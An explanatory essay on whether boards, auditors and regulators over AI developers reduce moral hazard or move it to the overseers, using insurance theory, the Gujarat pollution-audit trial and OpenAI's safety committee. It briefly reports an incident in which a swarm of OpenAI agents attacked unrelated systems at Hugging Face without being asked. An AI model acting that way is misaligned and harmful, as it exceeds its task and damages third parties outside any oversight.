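# Do oversight bodies over AI developers reduce moral hazard or move it to the overseers?

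## What moral hazard means for AI developers and for those who oversee them

Moral hazard is the temptation to act badly when one holds the power or the information and others suffer the consequences. The term comes from insurance, and economists now also apply it to banking, welfare, health care and other fields. In debates about artificial intelligence, it applies to the companies and teams that develop AI systems and can direct what those systems do (the builders). Builders may take risks that fall on other people, or use a powerful system for their own ends. The usual remedy is to give authority over them to an overseer, such as a board, a trust, an auditor, a regulator or a government. But overseers have their own interests, and builders can sometimes buy them, win them over or bypass them. So oversight may reduce the temptation, or it may only move it to the overseers.

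### From careless drivers to God-Emperors

Car insurance is the standard example of moral hazard, and *Contract Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) uses it to explain the idea to the public. A driver with full cover loses little in a crash, and so may become more careless. Full insurance causes this problem only if the driver's interests differ from the insurer's and the insurer cannot see everything the driver does.

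Suppose a driver can save $100 by skipping a brake repair, and that worn brakes add $500 to the expected cost of accidents. With full cover, the driver keeps the $100 and the insurer bears the $500. If the policy instead leaves the driver to pay 30 per cent of any loss, skipping the repair adds $150 to the driver's expected costs, so the repair is worth paying for. If the insurer could inspect the brakes every morning, it could return to full cover and refuse to pay only for accidents caused by neglected brakes.

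Moral hazard does not require an insurance policy. Winter (2023), in a survey of the theory of insurance contracts, observes that the general problem is identical to the hidden-action problem, in which a principal delegates a job to an agent who does it partly out of the principal's sight. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* describes the condition more broadly, as one in which someone has little or no economic reason to guard against a risk because the consequences will fall on somebody else.

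*Moral hazards in AGI development* (2016), a two-paragraph wiki entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, extends the term to the deliberate misuse of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky says moral hazard arises when the directors of such a system yield to temptation and use it for ends that everyone else would call bad, like "declaring themselves God-Emperors". As with an insured driver, the people who make the decision are not the ones who bear the consequences. But the directors act on purpose, while the driver is careless, and the driver's carelessness depends on the insurer not seeing it. The directors might act openly, because by then nobody could stop them.

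This wider use is close to the oldest one. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the phrase to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it to mean a mixture of bad character and temptation. They refused to insure people they considered moral hazards. Modern economists mean only the weakened incentive. Baker also argues that the usual economic accounts exaggerate how much insurance changes people's behavior in practice. The same caution applies to AI, because showing that a developer or an overseer faces a temptation does not show that anyone gave in to it.

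### Why builders need watching

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the classifiers that Anthropic runs to detect and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, the classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of serving users. Anthropic pays that cost, but nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. Amodei feared that companies would drop their classifiers to save money, since nothing required them to keep them. He called this a negative externalities problem that no single company can solve by voluntary action.

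Competition adds to moral hazard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks more acute. His main example was an incident earlier in the year involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident is weak evidence of actual harm. But it does show that the harm would fall on systems outside the agents' assigned task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

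Amodei noted in a January essay that AI companies have the greatest expertise on how to use their own models. Outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to disclose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), summarising the essay, warns that companies with so much money and power will have leaders who want to play down risk and hide warning signs from their own tests. Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance does little to address this because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud.

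Amodei has a stake in the outcome. Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees that a race for market share and investors' cash is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Anthropic was winning that race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A leader might gain from a slowdown and might overstate the danger to get one, which is a reason to discount Amodei's forecasts. His stake weakens the point about classifiers much less, because that point rests on who pays and who benefits. If anything, it strengthens the case for having someone else make the decision.

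Developers can fairly reply that they bear part of the harm themselves. Lawsuits and lost customers cost them money, and a catastrophe would reach their own families. Caution can also help them recruit. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. This pressure probably works well for practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see, but it works badly for a safeguard that a company quietly weakens, which is the hidden action that the economists had in mind. And in a catastrophe the developer would bear only a small part of the loss after keeping a large share of the profit. Amodei grants in the same essay that the race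 to the bottom is "very real", and he proposes legislation.

### The guards and their guards

If builders need watching because they hold power at other people's expense, so might whoever watches them. Yudkowsky's entry makes this its central warning. Anyone who recommends oversight, he writes, should "think hard about moral hazard in the overseers". Otherwise the hazard may simply pass to people who are even less trustworthy than the programmers. (His own remedy is joint consent, a rule under which an action goes ahead only if builder and overseer both agree to it.)

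Yudkowsky does not argue why overseers would be less trustworthy than developers, but Amodei's January essay gives one reason. It ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or abuse power by severity, and places democratic governments with strong AI above AI companies. Governments have legitimacy and infrastructure that companies lack. In the past, they were restrained partly because repression needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom would refuse. AI tools need very few operators, and Amodei fears there will be too few "fingers on the button". He may find governments scarier than companies because he runs one, but that would not affect whether his argument about operators is sound.

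The Roman satirist Juvenal raised this worry about two thousand years ago, when he asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. Plato had earlier taken the opposite view in the *Republic*, where Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules that self-interested people will follow, took up the question in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He explains that Juvenal's cynicism implies a second level of guards to watch the first, a third to watch the second, and so on without end. Since the supply of guards is finite, enforcement looks impossible.

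Hurwicz was less pessimistic about guarding the guards. He treats every real institution as a game in which people can make illegal moves as well as legal ones. Enforcement works when the consequences make the illegal moves less attractive than the legal ones. The same standard applies to guards, and he offers several ways to meet it with a finite number of them.

One way to prevent corruption among overseers is to rely on people whose ethical standards rule it out and who have the power or standing to discourage it in others. Hurwicz calls them intervenors. He thinks they exist but are rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them. This is a more modest version of Plato's answer. Another way is to elect supervisors, so that voters can remove them for tolerating corrupt guards below them. This puts the people the law protects at the top of the chain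 of supervision.

The third way is to have the guards watch one another in a circle. The first guard watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Three guards are therefore enough, and the regress never starts. Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must produce honest behaviour. Most of the difficulty seems to have moved into that condition, since three guards who watch one another closely could still agree to split the treasure.

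In Hurwicz's best example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Every level had supervisors, but supervision only determined who got a share. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation. Hurwicz thinks they acted out of self-interest, because the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Ending the scheme therefore required someone who gained more from exposing the bribes than from sharing them. He claims only that self-interest can sometimes keep overseers honest, which Juvenal thought nothing could do. Voters also can't do much about misconduct they never hear about, which is a serious limit when the conduct being overseen happens inside an AI company's training runs.

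### Four ways for an overseer to fail

Capture, the most familiar failure, occurs when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, whether through money, careers, a shared outlook or dependence on their information. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and historian David Moss use a stricter definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, under which industry must cause the capture by its own "intent and action", and regulation must consistently or repeatedly bend away from the public interest. The looser definition suits AI better because much of the danger involves no such intent. An overseer who has to learn about a system from the company that built it may come to see the risks as the company does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources as features that make capture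 more likely, and gives AI tools as a prime example of all three.

It is also easy to accuse a regulator of having been captured by the industry it oversees. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads. Olney wrote that such a commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. They compare hasty diagnoses to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him quarrel with his father a few days before. They think capture is real but often misdiagnosed, and that it can be limited.

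Collusion is a deal, open or tacit, in which overseer and builder both gain at the expense of those the overseer is meant to protect. Hurwicz's bribe-sharing agency is a pure case. Unlike a captured overseer, which may sincerely believe it is doing its job, a colluding one knows what it gains from the deal. With AI, that gain need not be money. A government might enforce rules less strictly against a builder in return for being allowed to use its models in ways the public would not accept. This may be part of why Amodei wants people to watch the companies' connection to the government as well as the companies themselves.

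An overseer can also be honest but so weak that the builder can ignore or replace it. Olney's letter describes this too. The courts had cut back the commission's functions, and he called its supervision "almost entirely nominal". A formal power can turn out to be weak when someone uses it, as when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he returned within days.

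The last risk is that overseers misuse their own power, which they can do without the developer's cooperation. Hurwicz mentions a newspaper story about court-appointed guardians who squandered the assets of the people in their care. The courts had given the guardians control to protect those people, and that control made the theft possible. An overseer who could direct a very capable AI system would control something far more valuable than a ward's savings. An overseer who could only halt the system would have less power to abuse, but the ability to halt a company's main product would still be valuable to anyone who wants a favour from that company.

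### Telling reduction from transfer

Oversight can leave the public in one of three positions. The hazard is reduced if the builder and overseer together have less to gain from acting badly, or less chance of getting away with it, than the builder had alone. In the brake example, this happens when the insurer really does inspect. The hazard is transferred if oversight leaves the temptation as large as before and only changes who faces it. This would happen if a government took control of a system away from its builder and answered to nobody for how it used that system.

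Oversight can also increase moral hazard. The developer may be as tempted as before to take risks, while the overseer brings a new temptation. A weak overseer may also reassure the public and so prevent a stronger one from being created. Olney saw this benefit for the railroads in the railroad commission, which satisfied the popular demand for supervision and stood as "a sort of barrier" between the railroads and the people.

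Four questions help to tell which of these outcomes a given arrangement is likely to produce:

- What can the overseer do alone?
- What does it gain from leniency or misuse?
- Who can remove it?
- Can the builder act without it?

The powers an overseer can use alone limit how much it can misuse its position. A body with the power to take over a model could misuse that power to seize it, while a body that can only publish reports could not. The question about gain covers fees, future jobs, political favours and access to the system itself, and signs of capture and collusion should appear first in the answers to it. A poor answer is grounds for suspicion but not proof, for the reason Carpenter and Moss give.

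An overseer that the builder can dismiss has a reason to be lenient and little power when it is strict, but if nobody can dismiss the overseer, there is no remedy when it goes bad. The most promising solution is usually to give the power of removal to a party that gains from honest oversight and can see enough to judge it, the role Hurwicz gave to voters and ambitious officials. Whether the builder can act without the overseer must be judged by what happens in practice, not by the text of a charter or statute. A builder can avoid oversight without corrupting anyone if it can find a more obliging auditor, appeal to someone above the overseer, or simply carry on.

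## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the overseer

Anyone who chooses their own auditor can look for an obliging one. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose their own pollution auditors for years, until a field experiment tested what would happen if someone else chose them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. The team of economists ran the trial with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factories correspond to AI developers and the auditors to their overseers, while the people who live with the dirty air and water bear the harm. The trial is unusually informative because the team could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements from the same factories.

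### How factories got their passes

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping effluent into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (3ie, 2019). (3ie funds evaluations of public policy and helped pay for this one.) In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factories hired and paid the auditors, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the state pollution control board.

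The formal safeguards were strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Audit prices suggest that these safeguards had little effect. Among factories that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors were very unlikely to be taking all the readings at that price. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board never followed up on them, but the court refused.

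An auditor in this system could not fine or close a factory, but it could write a report that might lead the board to do so. It therefore had little power to abuse, except that it could report a dirty factory as clean. The factory decided whether to hire it again. A factory could also skip the audit, but it then risked being closed and losing its water and electricity. About three in ten factories in the trial submitted no report in a given year. Some disputed that the rule applied to them, some had closed, and some took the risk.

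### What the trial changed

The sample was all 473 factories eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, the research team assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings unannounced, for the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges were not allowed to audit this class of factory, so they had no clients in the sample to protect.

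In the first year, the auditors knew about the re-checks but were not told of any penalty. In the second, the team tied the auditors' pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The clearest result was for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit, and that 73 per cent were between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

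Auditors were apparently writing down figures just under the limit, low enough to pass without attracting attention. Readings might also cluster there if factories cleaned up exactly as much as the law requires, or if a captured regulator had set the limit close to what most of them already emitted. But the colleges would then have found the same cluster, and they did not. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

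The new system cut such false passes by about 80 per cent. But auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings in the suspicious band, while the colleges found 14 per cent there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the pool assigned and paid it than when the factory did. Because the same firms behaved differently under different terms, the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

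A separate survey, about six months after the last audit visits, found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the economists cap the most extreme readings. They think those readings are genuine, because the same factories had bad records before.

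The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than a tenth of cases where a factory was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a factory exceeded it tenfold. Accurate audits therefore gave a reason to cut pollution only to the factories that the board was likely to punish. If the board had never acted, honest audits would presumably not have reduced pollution.

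### Why a false pass stops paying

The standard theory of such arrangements comes from the economist Jean Tirole. His working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which led to his 1986 article on collusion in organisations, adds a supervisor to the principal and agent of the hidden-action problem. The supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In Gujarat the board is the principal, the factory is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor.

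One of Tirole's examples is a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer who inspects a sample. If nobody can make secret payments, the firm can pay the engineer a flat salary, which leaves no reason to lie, and so learn whatever the engineer learns. But suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer, and the firm sees only that the parts have arrived. If the firm penalises the worker for reported faults, the two do better by reporting few faults and sharing the gain. The firm then learns nothing from the engineer's reports and would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole adds that the secret reward will usually be something other than money. The engineer becomes useful again if the firm can observe something else that depends on the quality of the parts, and re-checks served that purpose in Gujarat.

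A stripped-down version, with a fine and a chance of detection added, shows when a corrupt deal is worth making. Let a false pass save the factory S. With probability q somebody detects it, and the auditor pays a fine F and loses future income R. Lying therefore costs the auditor q(F + R) on average. If the factory saves more than that, it can offer a bribe somewhere between the two amounts and leave both of them better off. The deal pays when

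S > q(F + R).

Suppose that S is 100, F is 400 and R is 200. These numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. If the board detects one false pass in twenty, lying costs the auditor 0.05 × 600 = 30, and any bribe between 30 and 100 benefits both sides. If it detects one in five, lying costs the auditor 120, which is more than the factory would save, so no bribe benefits both. The auditor's cost equals the factory's saving when the board detects one in six.

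All this assumes that an honest auditor keeps its future income. When the client picks the auditor, the opposite is true, because an auditor who fails the factory loses its business and one who passes it gets hired again. R used to be part of the price of lying, and now it is part of the reward. If an auditor could be caught and still keep its clients, the deal would pay when

S + R > qF.

Catching one false pass in five was enough to deter them before, but now the two sides gain 300 between them against an expected fine of 80. The auditor doesn't need a bribe, since the repeat business alone is worth more than the expected fine. To deter false passes, the board would have to catch three in four. If it also took away the certificate of every auditor it caught, putting R at risk as well, it would still have to catch half.

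This fits the prices in Gujarat. Factories there seem to have bought false passes at a discount from auditors who competed for their business and saved money by skipping the measurements. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's theory to a similar case, in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor, so the supervisor has no findings to misreport.

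Tirole also concludes that long relationships make secret deals easier to enforce, which may be why organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants around. He adds that organisations tend to rely on impersonal rules because people in the middle of a hierarchy can sell any discretion they have. The trial's random assignment of auditors is one such rule. Random assignment has a drawback when an overseer needs time to understand what it is overseeing. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, might need assignments of more than a year. Evaluators who work inside AI companies face the same trade-off.

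### What the trial leaves open

The reforms were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The economists argue that the reforms depend on one another. With higher pay alone, auditors could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the factories. With re-checks alone, auditors who wanted more work would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would have achieved little if fees were too low to cover the measurements. The simple model supports the main point, because assignment determines which side R is on and re-checks raise q.

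Two comparisons offer suggestive evidence at best about the separate effects, because neither was randomised. Pollution readings in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, with no such jump under the old system. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at factories under the old system after a surprise re-check there.

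The bigger difficulty for AI is that a second measurement can't confirm an auditor's judgment that a system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Pollution is easier to check. In Gujarat, a college could return to the same chimney ten days later, use the same method and compare its reading with the auditor's. Even this check had a gap, because factories knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters for the day. With AI, the absence of a catastrophe wouldn't show whether the auditor was right or lucky, and if one happened, adjusting the auditor's fee would come too late to prevent it.

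Parts of an AI audit can be re-checked much as a chimney reading can. A second team can find out whether the company ran the tests it claims, whether a safeguard is switched on, and whether the same test gives the same score. In the model's terms, q could be high for a faked test result and close to zero for an overoptimistic judgement of what a result means. Paying auditors for accuracy would then work against faked results but do little about overoptimistic judgements, and it might encourage them to focus on whatever a re-check could catch.

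### Who runs the pool

A central pool takes the choice of auditor away from the factory and gives it to whoever runs the pool. That person could send lenient auditors to favoured factories, and the re-checkers could also take bribes. In the trial, the research team assigned the auditors and raised the money itself. The team had no need to please the factories, wanted to protect its study, and had to stay honest for only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade over time if, for example, the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

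The board adopted part of the system across the state in 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval. Its software now assigns auditors at random, so according to J-PAL neither the auditors nor the regulators have any say in who audits whom. Factories still pay for the audits, but the fee is fixed and they can't use it to reward a particular auditor or finding. Random assignment also deals with the most obvious way the temptation could have passed to the regulator, since officials who can't choose the auditor can't take bribes for that choice.

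The re-checks did not survive as well. 3ie found that by 2019 the board still had nobody repeating the auditors' measurements on site, and its officials were reading through the reports themselves. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie suspects the cause was a shortage of staff and money, or the influence of existing auditors. In the model's terms, the board had corrected R but left the detection rate, q, low, and the deal is still profitable when q is one in twenty.

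Outsiders have had trouble judging the results. According to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*, India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, complained that the reports were not public and left out chimney emissions data, which defeated the scheme's purpose.

Writers on AI have proposed similar arrangements. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator choose the auditors of AI companies or that a central fund pay them, which would avoid the problem of developers paying their verifiers directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also holds that payment should not depend on the results, but notes that few people have the necessary expertise. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the trial. If there were only a handful of firms to audit AI companies, even random assignment would repeatedly send the same auditors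 to the same companies, some of which might later hire them.

India has since extended outside audits to the whole country, but its rules only partly follow the lesson from Gujarat. The 2025 national rules provide for assigning auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies with which they have financial or professional ties, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But companies may also hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance, and the rules do not address the conflict of interest that comes from who pays, as Mongabay India reported in *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). A new agency will certify and monitor the auditors, but Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, told Mongabay India that it too could become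 "pliant to industry or government pressures" unless it stays independent.

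## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

The factories in Gujarat could drop an auditor they disliked, but at OpenAI the overseers had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. The company started as a nonprofit research lab, and when it added a business, it left the nonprofit's board in charge. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

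### A dismissal that lasted less than a week

When the board fired Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure and the board gave way, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. A later independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety.

The two explanations are compatible. Part-time directors learn about a company mainly from the people who run it. If they stop believing the chief executive, they can't judge whether the company's models are safe, even if no particular model worries them. But the review is evidence against the story that the directors fired Altman to stop something dangerous.

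In May 2026, Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified by recorded deposition at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, argued that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said the board's concerns included complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, resistance to oversight, and lies. She said the nonprofit structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

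Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board dismissed him. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Altman was asked on the stand whether he was trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not told the truth.

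This testimony supports the board's original complaint and makes it less likely that the board acted in a sudden panic. It doesn't settle the matter, because McCauley was describing a dispute she had lost, in a case brought by a competitor, and no court has ruled on who was right. The jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late, and did not reach the merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

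Musk's side also paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how nonprofit boards should behave. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out safe. Whether or not the assumption was true, his standard seems right, because a board that forgives a skipped review when nothing goes wrong is rewarding executives for luck.

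### What the states obtained in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent, worth $130 billion at the time according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

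An owner with 26 per cent would normally lose any contested vote. But the Foundation also holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the right to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records this arrangement. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object to the restructuring. In return it accepted several terms that bear on safety:

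- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
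- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives the information that its members get.

The committee was much weaker at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. He left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. From then on the committee was to receive regular reports on the testing of current and future models, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The memorandum turned these internal arrangements into promises to a state. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, a San Francisco court can settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

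The states did less about the people who hold these powers. At first, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". These directors must take yearly training on where their duties lie, and the company's compliance chief helps deliver it.

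Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

### Why the chief executive still decides

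Altman still controls ordinary release decisions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, an employee group called the Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though the board's safety committee can step in.

There are fair reasons for this division. A nonprofit board oversees the officers and does not manage the organisation, as Schizer told the jury, and the committee's part-time directors could hardly run every launch. The division also limits moral hazard on the committee's side, because members who chose what to release and when would be builders themselves, and somebody would have to oversee them. The drawback is that the person with perhaps the most to gain from a release also frames the question for the committee.

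If the safety committee does nothing, a model stays unreleased if the committee has a true right of approval, but the release goes ahead if it only has a power to halt. The memorandum mentions both powers, and the contract that sets out the approval right is not public. OpenAI's other documents don't make clear which power the committee has. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, sends material changes to the committee "for oversight" and does not mention its approval. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that it still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

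### How the committee has used its power

The best available evidence is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before a final review had delayed a model. He also said that the committee had met no pushback.

The committee's power to delay models is real, and the mention of a final review suggests that it looks at models before release. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The testimony is consistent with two brief delays to minor products or two long delays to flagship models. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for what the company will readily accept.

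The biggest slowdown on record had no visible connection to the committee. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its framework. It promised to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and expanded its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the amount being monitored.

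The announcement does not mention the committee, though it may have pressed for these steps in private. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier and another such incident would have hurt the company as well as the victims. Not For Private Gain reports that the large training run restarted on 28 August, before OpenAI had updated its framework to specify safeguards for a model at the critical level.

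### A new director and a disputed team

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano helped develop training AI from human feedback and is one of the best-known researchers on the risk of losing control of AI. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment gave the Foundation a second director without a seat on the company's board. The states had required this within a year of the restructuring (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

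Christiano (2026) gave his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He did not think AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

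Christiano is plausibly one of Hurwicz's intervenors, people whose standing discourages misconduct in others. He can also understand technical evidence without the company's help, so the committee will probably rely less on executives' explanations. However, he still depends on the company to provide the evidence.

That makes the organisation of OpenAI's safety staff important. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two accounts agree on much of the substance. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin's original article argued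 that no single team now had the whole picture, although its publisher later conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

The arrangement may work well, because specialists sitting with the people who build a system might notice problems sooner. But a committee of part-time directors would then have to piece together the overall risk from several teams or rely on one executive's summary. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired several people to give away money.

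### Three dismissals and a letter

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

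OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

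The researchers were more specific. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting work and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

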